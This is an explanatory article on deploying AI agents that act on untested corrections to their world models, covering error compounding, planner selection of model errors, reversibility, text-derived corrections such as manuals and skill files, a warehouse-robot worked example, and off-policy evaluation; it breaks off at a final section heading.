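# Deploying agents on corrections that were never tested in the real environment

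## What an untested correction is and how it leads an agent astray

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to reach a goal, such as a robot that carries goods through a warehouse or a language model that operates a company's software. Most agents rely on some picture of how their environment works, and that picture changes often. An engineer adjusts a simulator, a supplier revises a manual, a user leaves a note, or the agent stores a lesson from its last task. The agent may then act on the change before anyone has tried it in the environment. Whoever releases the change has to decide whether to allow this, and with what precautions. Research on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from rewards), on robots trained in simulation and on language-model agents partly answers that question.

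### Policies, world models and corrections

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic set-up as a loop in which the agent acts, receives an observation from the environment, updates its internal state and acts again. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. A policy's value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it.

A world model predicts what an action will lead to, and it can be part of the agent or a tool the agent uses. For a robot, the prediction may be a position. For a language-model agent, it may be the next web page or the output of a command. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this second kind of predictor a text world model.

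A skilled agent can still fail because it is misinformed. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to synthesize a compound X. The agent knows how to heat, purify and analyse samples, but it assumes that X is stable up to 120 °C, when X decomposes at 100 °C. It heats the sample to 100 °C and ruins it. Better laboratory technique would not have helped, because the error was in the agent's world model.

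A correction is any change to what an agent assumes about its environment, whether the change is in model weights, memory, instructions or code. A text-derived correction comes from written material such as a manual, a note or a person's feedback. Language-guided world models accept such text directly as input. A correction is untested until someone has acted on it in the real environment and compared the result with the prediction. That comparison is a real-environment test, which the literature also calls interactive validation.

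### What a real-environment test adds

Old data and documents describe what happened to someone else, or to the same agent when it did something else. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) says that static data "cannot answer back" when the agent tries something new. For example, a record of slow crossings, however long, doesn't show what happens during a fast one.

Even a record of the right action doesn't settle what lesson to draw from it. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a study of how agents store lessons from finished tasks, points out that a single past run cannot establish that a lesson is correct, that it holds generally, or that it still holds now. In the compound X example, temperature, heating time or the vessel could have caused the sample to decompose, and the agent needs further trials to tell these causes apart. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also found that some written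 lessons help in situations close to the one they came from but do harm in slightly different ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore do not count the event that suggested a rule as sufficient evidence for it. Before acting, their system specifies which result would support the rule and which would refute it, and it records the test as inconclusive if the required condition never occurred. One batch of X decomposing at 90 °C is not enough either; the result has to recur in a later episode with a different batch. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the complete system raised one language model's success rate to 66.4%, from 42.5% for the same agent without learned rules. This comparison does not isolate how much of the gain came from testing.

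Researchers disagree about what an agent may do with a hypothesis before it has been tested. Wang and colleagues let the agent treat an unvalidated hypothesis as a reason to run an experiment, but not as a guide for ordinary work. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) is more permissive. It lets the agent use a new hypothesis in its next decision, and requires a check against later observations only before the agent applies the hypothesis to other tasks. This rule is attractive where mistakes have minor consequences. It is riskier elsewhere, because two mechanisms can turn a modest error in the world model into a large one in the agent's behaviour.

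### Small errors compound

An agent usually plans more than one step ahead by chaining predictions, each starting from the state the previous one produced. The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, bounds how much the model's errors can distort the estimated value of a policy.

Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which rewards lose weight with every step into the future. The highest possible value of a policy is then 1/(1 − γ). Let ε be the largest one-step error of the world model, measured in total variation: the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, in the worst situation. If the model gets the rewards themselves right, the true value V of any fixed policy and the value V̂ that the model predicts satisfy

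|V − V̂| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

The first factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because misplacing a share ε of the probability at one step can make the estimate of total discounted future reward wrong by up to γε/(1 − γ). The second arises because the model can repeat the error at every later step, and the discounted number of steps is also 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, and the highest possible value is 100. If a world model has ε = 0.01, meaning it misplaces at most one per cent of the probability at any step, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 99. The guarantee is then almost empty, because a policy that the model rates at 99.5 could be worth only 0.5 without violating the lemma. Bringing the bound down to 10 would require a one-step error of about one in a thousand. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of only 0.9 out of 10, so the same error matters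 much less for short plans.

Part of this pessimism is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the standard argument lets the misplaced probability pile up until it exceeds all the probability there is. They tracked instead how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t. For correct rewards their bound is

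1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 49.7 in the same example. No better bound exists, because a very simple case attains it. Suppose the model predicts that a machine will run forever and earn 1 per step, while the real machine has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good. The predicted value is 100 and the true value about 50.3.

Even with the improvement, there is also almost no guarantee for an agent that uses the model to choose its policy. Lobel and Parr show that such an agent can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the value error. With a value error of 49.7, that is about 99.5 out of 100.

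A worst-case bound does not mean that failure is likely, and measured results vary widely. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had small language models on consumer hardware predict the states of three small artificial worlds, one of them a software project with a backlog and bugs. All 24 twenty-step runs contained at least one error, and in the software world the first mistake came at step 2.3 on average. Li and colleagues cite single-step accuracy of about 99% for trained models in structured text environments. At that rate, if errors are independent, 82% of twenty-step runs and 37% of hundred-step runs would be fully correct. The 99% figure is also an average, whereas the ε of the lemma is a maximum, and a correction may well concern a rare situation in which the model is less accurate than average.

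Schwoebel and colleagues avoid the accumulation by having a language model write the world's rules as a program, which reproduced all 24 runs exactly. But a program that runs exactly will also repeat any false rule it contains. Their automatic checks test whether a program respects declared constraints. When a weak model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every one, although none reproduced all the rules correctly.

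Observing the real state after each step helps less than one might expect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first observation and then worked from its own five-step predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it observe the real outcome and replan after every action raised this to 30%. The main obstacle was evidently that the planner compared a short imagined future with a distant target, not that its errors accumulated.

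### Planning selects errors

The simulation lemma treats errors as something that happens to a plan. A planner also goes looking for them, without anyone intending it to.

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the world model's estimates of their value have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 on average, so the chosen plan looks about 2.5 better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and illustrated it with three equal options, for which the expected disappointment is 0.85. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces that example. The expected disappointment keeps growing as the planner searches more options, but more slowly, and reaches about 3.2 with a thousand.

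The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that all plans are equally good. If one plan is far better than the rest, the planner will usually find it and the effect shrinks. A false correction breaks the independence assumption and makes the problem worse, because it raises the estimates of all the plans that depend on it together. The planner will then favour the plans that depend most on the false claim, even without chance errors in their estimates.

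This problem has been familiar in reinforcement learning for years. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents whose behaviour ends up tuned to the errors in their model. Good average accuracy offers little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that a model can perform well overall but overrate a few rare cases, and that an optimizer will pick exactly those.

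Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this within single searches. Their planner drew 300 candidate action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, drew new candidates around those, and repeated the cycle 30 times. They executed the current plan in a simulator after every round. On a task that requires moving through a door between two rooms, the plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout and separated failing plans from successful ones no better than chance, so only execution exposed the failures. The training data for this task contained position labels that disagreed with the images, and the search exploited what the model had wrongly learned from them, much as an agent can be misled by a false correction.

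Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, Tian and colleagues found seven in which the final plan failed 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, this failure rate was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) separates the effect of search from that of error. With a learned scorer, harder search lowered the true return on every task except one; with a perfect scorer, it preserved or improved the return, again with one exception. So search is mostly harmless by itself but does damage when combined with a flawed scorer. However, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on the same models and found all of them over-optimistic by similar amounts. It found no sign that adding a gradient-based optimizer to random sampling exploited the models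 more than sampling alone. A cautious reading is that selection of errors is a common hazard, but its size has to be measured for each system.

### What the correction allows, and what the agent can undo

Corrections differ in how much they expose an agent to error. Some rule out an action the agent would otherwise have taken, while others permit something new. The system of Wang and colleagues uses learned rules in both ways, to discard a candidate action whose precondition fails and to assemble a plan that was not among the candidates.

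A false correction that permits an action is usually riskier than one that restricts the agent, because it leads the agent to do something untried, whereas a false restriction usually makes it forgo a benefit and stay with behaviour that people have already seen. The planner increases this difference because it seeks out actions that newly look attractive and drops those that look worse. But a restriction can do real harm when it blocks the only safe option or forces a detour through unfamiliar situations. A false restriction also tends to persist, because the agent never takes the forbidden action and so never collects the observation that would refute the rule.

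It also matters whether the agent can undo its action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that one can only compensate for at a cost, and actions with permanent effects. Only different tools or a different order of work can make actions easier to undo; a better planner or language model cannot.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the tool calls of software agents into five classes and set three requirements for exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup therefore cannot undo a message that people have already read. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy also erased work that somebody else had added in the meantime. They treat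 reversibility and severity separately because an action that can be compensated for later may still cause serious harm first.

If an action is reversible and its effects are mild, it often makes sense to just try it, which tests the correction. The difficult cases are corrections that permit the agent to take irreversible actions.

### A warehouse robot with new wheels

The calculations use an invented example of that difficult kind. A warehouse robot crosses an aisle many times a day. With its old wheels, it needed 2.0 m to stop, so it crosses slowly. A technician fits new wheels and adds a note to the robot's instructions saying that the stopping distance is now 1.2 m, but nobody has measured it on this floor.

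Crossing fast saves 10 seconds and is safe if the robot can stop within 1.5 m. The note therefore counts as wrong here only if the true stopping distance exceeds 1.5 m. If the distance is 1.4 m, the note is inaccurate but harmless. Above 1.5 m, each fast crossing has a 2% chance of a collision, which loses 3,000 seconds of work.

Let p be the probability that the note is wrong. The expected time lost to collisions is p × 0.02 × 3,000 = 60p seconds per crossing, so the expected gain from crossing fast is 10 − 60p seconds, which is positive only if p is below one in six.

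| Chance p that the note is wrong | Expected gain per fast crossing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 seconds |
| 5% | 7 seconds |
| 10% | 4 seconds |
| 16.7% (one in six) | 0 seconds |
| 30% | −8 seconds |
| 50% | −20 seconds |

Someone who is 70% confident that the note is right should still keep the robot slow, because the possible loss is so much larger than the saving that speeding up requires more confidence. The opposite note, that the new wheels brake worse, would be a restricting correction. If the robot followed that note and it was wrong, the robot would lose a little time at each crossing.

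This small case shows both mechanisms. A world model that accepts a wrong note predicts a 100% chance of a safe crossing, when the true chance is 98%. That one-step error of 0.02 in total variation makes an expected loss of 50 seconds look like a gain of 10. A route planner that minimizes travel time will then send the robot through as many fast crossings as it can find, because the corrected model predicts the time savings but not the collisions.

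Whoever decides about the note can use four safeguards. Uncertainty estimation is meant to give a defensible value for p, or for the range of stopping distances consistent with the evidence. Conservative planning makes the robot choose using a deliberately low estimate of an action's value where little is known, for instance by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. A simulator, or for software agents a sandbox (an isolated copy of the software environment), lets the corrected agent act where a collision does no damage. Only staged release produces outcomes from the warehouse itself. It allows fast crossings in a small share of cases first and increases that share only if the results are good.

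## Finding out what a text-derived correction rests on

The technician's note gives the robot a single number, a stopping distance of 1.2 m. It makes sense to find out where that number came from before estimating how likely it is to be wrong, because a phone call can be more informative than a calculation. A reviewer should ask who observed the stopping distance, where and when, under what conditions it holds, and what the agent will do differently once it accepts the number.

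*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat a first-hand observation differently from a claim that an untrusted agent passed on. The same goes for people. If the technician copied the figure from the wheel supplier's data sheet instead of measuring it, the reviewer has to ask how the supplier measured it. The chain can be longer among software agents, since one may summarize a log, a second may store the summary and a third may act on it months later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) therefore treats every stored memory as a piece of evidence, with an origin, a revision history and conditions under which it is valid.

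Knowing where a statement came from doesn't show that it is true, because the source may have been wrong or a later event may have cancelled the statement. *TRACE* (2026), a system that manages the working notes of several cooperating agents, records a statement's source separately from whether it has been cancelled. Its example is a genuine booking confirmation, which can still be traced after the customer cancels the booking. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that the link from a note to its source also stays correct after a newer record replaces that source.

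How much effort to spend on the other questions depends on the last one, about the agent's behaviour. If the robot would act the same with and without the note, there is nothing to check. Here the note makes it cross fast, so the reviewer has to find out whether anything in this aisle could increase the stopping distance beyond the safe limit of 1.5 m.

A text-derived correction can fail in three ways. The text may be false, the agent may misread or ignore a true text, or the text may be true of a different setting, such as another floor, another version of the software, or another project. Each failure needs its own check, and a reviewer who rules out one still knows little about the others.

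How easily an agent misreads a text depends partly on how the text reaches it. A world model can take a manual as input and adjust its predictions. A developer can put a note or an instruction file into the agent's context, which is the text a language model processes when it answers. An engineer can also edit a fact directly into the model's weights. Researchers have studied all three routes, mostly with true texts.

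### Manuals for a world model

*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the early experiment that comes closest to the wheel note. Its motivating example is a robot on a slippery floor. If a person adds the fact that the floor is slippery to the robot's world model, the robot handles every object more carefully, because all its policies depend on that model. Without a world model, the person would have to adapt each policy separately. The shared model saves human effort, as the paper says, but it would also spread a false sentence to every task.

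The test environment was MESSENGER, a simple game on a 10-by-10 grid. The player meets three figures. One carries a message, one is the goal and one is an enemy. The player earns 0.5 points for picking up the message and another point for delivering it to the goal. If the player touches the enemy, or reaches the goal without the message, the player loses a point and the game ends. Each figure also has one of twelve identities, such as a mage, an aeroplane or a ship, and it chases the player, flees or stands still.

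The roles change from game to game, so looking at the grid does not reveal whether the mage is an enemy. The manual does. It has one sentence per figure, which gives its identity, movement and role in varying words ("plane", "jet" or "airliner", for example). The world model learned what such sentences mean from about 100,000 recorded games with their manuals. It then had to predict games of three levels of difficulty:

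- On the easy level, the three figures had never appeared together in training, but each kept its usual role and movement.
- On the medium level, the three had appeared together, but each now had a new role, a new movement or both.
- The hard level combined the two changes.

Zhang and colleagues compared three models. One read the manual, one had no text, and one received a perfect parse, which gave the correct identity, role and movement of each figure in place of the sentences. They measured how often a predicted reward or penalty was correct. On the hard level, this precision was 0.70 with the manual, 0.15 without text and 0.77 with the perfect parse. The model without text relied on patterns from its training games. In one case, it treated a whale as an enemy when the whale was carrying the message.

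New agents then learned entirely inside these world models. In the main version, a simulated expert supplied the action to take in each situation in the agent's imagined games. The agents played the real game only after training, in 30 different set-ups per level.

| World model | Reward precision, easy | Reward precision, hard | Real return, easy | Real return, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
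| Manual | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Perfect parsing | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.91 |

The highest possible return is 1.5, but the expert did not try to avoid the enemy and so would not have reached it reliably either. On the hard level, using the manual turned an average loss into a clear gain without any trials in the real game. This is good evidence that an agent can benefit from an untested text-derived correction.

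However, every manual in the experiment was accurate and covered every figure, which no supplier's data sheet does for a warehouse. The experiment therefore measures only the loss from misreading, which is the gap between the return with the manual and the return with the perfect parse. That loss was close to zero on the easy level and 0.29 points on the hard level, but each of the two hard-level returns has an uncertainty of about 0.2, so the size of the loss is not well established. The pattern still makes sense, because corrections usually concern familiar things that no longer behave as they used to, which is what the hard level tests.

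The results also depended on the skill of the expert who taught the agents. In another version, the expert supplied whole plans, and the agent imitated the ones its world model rated highest. With a good expert, agents that had the manual scored 0.44 on the hard level. With a mediocre one, they scored 0.13, compared with −0.33 without the manual.

A model given the text didn't necessarily use it. Zhang and colleagues designed a mechanism that matches each sentence in a manual to the figure it describes. A standard Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, received the same manuals and reached a precision of 0.50 on the hard level. Some of its training runs did as well as the model with the matching mechanism, and others did as badly as the model without text. A third variant used the 2023 version of ChatGPT to identify the figure in each sentence. ChatGPT identified all three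 figures correctly in 88% of the hard games, but the resulting world model had a precision of only 0.25.

Those world models were small and learned their language almost from scratch. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead used general-purpose language models as world models for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Before the agent acts, the language model predicts where each candidate action would lead, and the agent takes the most promising one. The system looks up tutorials, such as a program's official help pages, and adds them to the world model's input.

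They first tested what the language models could predict unaided. Three models picked the screen that would follow a given action from two options, and were right 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they wrote complete plans, the plans matched the official procedure in 50% to 65% of 40 tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing between two screens is much easier than writing a whole plan. But they are consistent with a model that can predict roughly what a button does without being able to predict the order of steps a particular program requires.

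With the tutorials, agreement rose to between 85% and 95%. The judge, another language model, compared each plan with the same kind of tutorial text that the planner had just read, so a high score shows only that the planner understood the tutorial. If the tutorial had described a menu that no longer exists, a plan that used the menu would have scored just as well.

Success in the actual software is a better measure, and the gains there were smaller. Mei and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 23.4% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 16.3% on WebArena, a set of web tasks. The OSWorld figure comes from an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 38.5% of the tasks, up from 31.2% with a world model that had no tutorials. The WebArena figure comes from an agent based on Qwen 2.5, which improved from 24.5% to 28.5%. A later model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved from 62.1%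 to 67.8% on OSWorld, so the benefit did not disappear as models became stronger.

How the agent received the tutorials also mattered. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received them directly, without a world model to simulate their consequences, its success rate on OSWorld was 27.8%, about the same as the 28.5% it achieved with no help. The tutorials extended the useful planning range only slightly. With them, success rose until the world model looked about three steps ahead and then fell, while without them it stopped improving after two.

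These results have two further limits. Mei and colleagues drew the main test from tasks for which a tutorial existed, which was about a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld and somewhat over a third of the task types in WebArena. The search also sometimes returned accurate but irrelevant texts, such as instructions for formatting dates when the task was to calculate employees' ages from their birthdays. In the cases Mei and colleagues examined, such a mismatch never caused failure on a task that the world model could handle without tutorials. They suspect this is because they had instructed the model to use its own knowledge when a tutorial did not fit the screen. That is reassuring about irrelevant texts, but a plausible text that was slightly wrong would be harder for the model to reject.

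### Notes and skill files in the context

Today, people usually correct language-model agents in a simpler way, by editing a file that the agent reads. Coding agents commonly use a context file for the whole project, often called AGENTS.md, and skill files, each with instructions for one type of task.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a maintainer revises a skill file. The researchers reconstructed the histories of 3,159 such files and looked for revisions that added a checkable rule, such as a command to run or a document to read first. From these they built 396 requests that each needed the new rule but did not mention it. For instance, one project had added a rule that the agent must read a certain index before filing a note, and the matching request was to file a note about a marketing strategy. An answer counted as compliant if it contained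 the required path or command.

Sixteen open-weight models answered 300 of these requests with the old file and with the new one. Compliance rose by 41 percentage points on average, from about 25% to 66%. Part of this increase is repetition, because a model is more likely to write a path it has just seen. In a control experiment, stating the rule produced 15 points more compliance than a sentence that only named the path or command. The new file raised compliance mainly through rules that named something the old file had not mentioned. Where the old file already contained the path or command, the new file added only 8 points.

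Measuring only whether an agent repeats or obeys a correction is likely to overestimate how much the correction helps. In 80 tasks where four agents could run commands and write files, the revision made the agents take the required action 23 points more often. Human judges, who did not know which version an agent had used, found the final result correct 10 points more often, averaged over the three agents they assessed. For the strongest of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 6 points, and the data were compatible with no improvement. The figures of 41, 23 and 10 points come from different tasks and models, so they should not be read as a steady loss. On the 36 tasks that allowed a direct comparison, the rate of correct final results rose less than the rate of required actions, but the difference could be due to chance.

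In these tests the skill file was already in the context. In normal use an agent sees only the file's name and a short description, and decides whether to open it. About half of the gain in required actions then remained (51%, with an uncertainty range of 28% to 75%). Wang, Zhao and colleagues traced how the rest was lost for two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the file in 88% of runs, but saw the new rule in only 69% of those, because the test system cut long files in the middle. Once it had seen the rule, it took the required action 88% of the time. Multiplying the three shares gives roughly 53%. For Qwen 3.5-27B the shares were 89%, 71% and 61%, or about 39% overall. Even a clearly worded correction in the right file can therefore fail to change the agent's behaviour in about half of the cases where it matters.

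Two other studies seem to contradict the finding that revised files change what agents do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on real programming tasks with and without a project-wide context file. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks (p = 0.87) and 2 points on another (p = 0.37). Files written by the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

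The agents followed the instructions in the files, but this mostly did not help. They used uv, a tool that installs software packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, looked into why. In 288 runs of two agents on 17 tasks, the success rate was about the same without a context file, with the file always present, and with reference pages that the agent could consult. The rates were 53%, 56% and 56% for Claude Code, and 59%, 57% and 53% for Codex. Khatri then examined attempts that had failed by only a few tests. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but built a system that retried after the failure. The agent lacked design skill, which no fact in the context file would have supplied. Khatri calculates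 that a study this small would miss even a true difference of 30 percentage points almost half the time, so the explanation is more useful than the null result.

It also contains an exception that is closer to the wheel note than the average result is. One project's file warned that the complete test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. The result comes from a few tasks and Khatri calls it exploratory, but it is what one would expect when a file gives the agent a specific fact it could not easily guess.

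The studies differ mainly in which tasks they chose. Wang, Zhao and colleagues deliberately selected requests that needed the new rule. Gloaguen and colleagues and Khatri used ordinary tasks, many of which would have had the same result without the file. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also checked later changes to the files that a rule covered, and estimated that only 25% of those changes needed the rule. At that rate, a 23-point gain in required actions shrinks to about 6 points across all relevant work, too small a gain for a study of Khatri's size to detect.

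An unchanged average score is therefore weak evidence for or against a correction. A false note about the stopping distance would affect the robot's performance only in the aisle, not in charging, loading or sorting. The review has to include situations in which the correction changes the action, even if they are rare in daily operation.

Sound files can also do damage when they were written for another setting. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) confirmed 125 cases in which an agent failed a task with one skill file but succeeded at the same task with another file or with none. They tested the files that came with the tasks and similar ones from public sharing sites. Files on an obviously unrelated subject rarely caused the failures. In 86 cases the agent followed a file on the right topic and got a required element wrong or left it out. In 24 it put the result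 in the wrong place, and in 13 the file's assumptions did not match the software environment.

Dong and colleagues searched for failures among thousands of possible combinations, so these numbers show how skill files fail but can't be used to estimate how often. In 87 of the 125 cases, the comparison was with a run that used a different skill file, so only the other 38 show an agent that would have succeeded with no file. Reviewers, and apparently agents, can easily spot a file on the wrong subject, but a file on the right subject with the wrong path or version looks like good advice.

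General evidence that skill files help agents is only weak evidence that a factual correction will. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classified how skills affected agents and found that in 65.7% of cases the skill kept the agent to a steady procedure, while in only 4.5% it supplied a fact the agent lacked. The wheel note is of the second type. A developer who has seen many skill files improve an agent's work has mostly seen them organize that work, which doesn't show that the agent will handle a new fact equally well.

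### Facts edited into the weights

An engineer can also change the model itself through model editing, which alters a language model's weights or attaches a small extra module to them so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, without the expense of retraining. Published success rates were around 96%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test under more realistic conditions and found an average of 38.5% for six methods on one model, with a range from about 1% to 61%.

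The older tests helped the edited models in two ways. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before. The tests supplied the correct previous pieces at every step, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid errors that came after that point. One edited model, asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen but then repeated the name over and over. Another correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" but then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. In one comparison, a method that scored 100% with the cut-off scored 20% when the model determined where its answer ended.

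Corrections rarely come one at a time, and repeated editing made the results much worse. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%. The models had also lost much of their unrelated knowledge, giving the expected answer to only about a fifth of the control questions. When Yang and colleagues edited 100 facts in five batches, later batches erased facts from the earlier ones. One method avoided the damage to unrelated knowledge by storing its edits in a separate module, but it hardly ever produced the new answer under realistic questioning.

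The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current systems or newer editing methods. The flaws in the older tests apply more widely. Someone who receives an edited model with a report of 96% success should ask how the testers phrased their questions, whether the model wrote its whole answer unaided, and how the edit affected neighbouring facts.

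Weight edits are also harder to review than notes in a file. A person can read or delete a note, and it can include its source, date and conditions. An engineer who edits weights has to record these elsewhere. A fact like the stopping distance, which depends on the wheels, the floor and the load and will change again at the next repair, is better stored in a readable note or an entry in the world model.

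### The three failures and the wheel note

Suppose the reviewer calls the technician and learns that the 1.2 m came from the supplier's data sheet.

If the text is false, either the technician miscopied the number or the supplier's figure was wrong to begin with. Comparing the text with the data sheet shows whether the technician miscopied the number. Confirming the supplier's figure requires an independent measurement, because a dealer's website that repeats the data sheet adds no evidence.

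A reviewer can check whether the robot misreads the note without moving a robot. The reviewer queries the planner for its intended speed in a list of situations, once with the note and once without, as Dong and colleagues did when they compared runs with and without a skill file. The list should include cases where the note should make no difference, such as a second robot that still has its old wheels and needs 2.0 m to stop. If the planner speeds up that robot too, it has applied a true sentence to the wrong object, which is the mistake that the special mechanism in MESSENGER was meant to prevent.

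The robot might also ignore the note and go on crossing slowly, which can mislead the reviewer. After a month without collisions, the reviewer may conclude that the new stopping distance is correct, even though the robot never relied on it. Ignoring a restricting note is directly dangerous, because a robot that ignores a warning about worse brakes will drive too fast.

The note may also be true only of the supplier's test track. If tyre grip limits the braking, and ignoring the delay before the brakes act, the stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the friction between tyre and floor. A distance of 1.2 m becomes 1.5 m if friction in the aisle is 20% lower than on the test track, or if the robot crosses about 12% faster than in the supplier's test. If the brakes are the limit instead, a load that raises the robot's total mass by a quarter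 has the same effect. Dust, a polished floor or a full shelf could plausibly use up the whole margin.

An example with invented probabilities shows which question is worth the most effort. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the figure is wrong by enough to matter, a 2% chance that the planner applies it to a robot it does not cover, and a 15% chance that it holds on the test track but not in this aisle. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.85, or 19.2%. That is above the one-in-six limit at which fast crossing is no longer worthwhile. The table shows what happens when the reviewer rules out one failure completely and leaves the others unchanged.

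| Failure ruled out | Remaining chance of failure | Expected gain per fast crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | −1.5 seconds |
| The figure is false | 16.7% | 0 seconds |
| The planner misapplies it | 17.6% | −0.5 seconds |
| It does not hold in this aisle | 4.9% | 7 seconds |

Learning that the supplier tested on a similar floor, at the robot's crossing speed and with a full load would change the decision, even if some doubt remained, while checking the source document more carefully would hardly change it. The reviewer should record whatever they learn in the note itself, for example as "1.2 m at 2 m/s, unloaded, dry concrete, supplier's test", so that the next reader can see that nobody has measured the stopping distance with a load. If the supplier cannot describe its test, the 15% stays as it is, and the robot should keep crossing slowly unless other evidence turns up.

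## Checking whether past data can confirm the correction

The warehouse's logs may hold better evidence than the supplier's data sheet. Robots record their speed, position and braking, and a year of logs can contain hundreds of thousands of crossings. If some of these crossings resemble what the robot would do under the corrected note, a reviewer can estimate the outcome without a new trial. Whether this works depends mainly on coverage, which is how fully past data contain the situations and actions that the new policy would produce.

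### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from records that another policy produced. Its basic method, importance sampling, has three steps:

1. At each step of a recorded run, divide the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the old policy took it.
2. Multiply these ratios over the whole run. The product is the weight of the run.
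3. Multiply each run's total reward by its weight, and average the results over all runs.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that the method in effect picks out the past runs that match the new policy.

If a plan requires a new action five times in a row, and past behaviour took that action one time in ten, only one logged run in 100,000 matches the plan. Each matching step has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10, so a fully matching run has a weight of 10⁵, or 100,000, and every other run has a weight of zero.

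| How often past behaviour took the new action | Matching runs, 1 step | Matching runs, 5 steps | Matching runs, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 2.9 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Never | none | none | none |

The effective sample size measures how much evidence remains after the weighting. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, all matching runs have the same weight, so the effective sample size is the number of matches, about ten out of a million logged runs.

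The effective sample size is larger when the new policy is closer to past behaviour. With 100,000 runs, it would be about 600 if the policy took the new action at random half of the time, and about 59,000 if it did so 20% of the time. But these figures don't apply to the policy the reviewer wants to know about, which always takes the new action.

The average is also erratic when there are few matches. If a million runs contain 13 successful matches instead of the expected 10, the estimated success rate is 130%. Weighted importance sampling keeps the estimate within the range of observed rewards by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. However, it is biased in small samples, and if the only match succeeded, the estimate would be 100%.

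Both versions assume that the records contain everything that influenced the old choices. If staff let a robot cross fast only when the aisle was empty, and the log doesn't show who was in the aisle, the fast crossings will look safer than they are. Reweighting can't remove this error. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas and Persson (2026) study how a company should collect records for this purpose. If the old policy mostly takes actions known to give good results, the estimates vary less, but the records may lack the actions that a later policy takes. Some deliberate variation among safe actions makes future logs more useful.

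### How much data a guarantee needs

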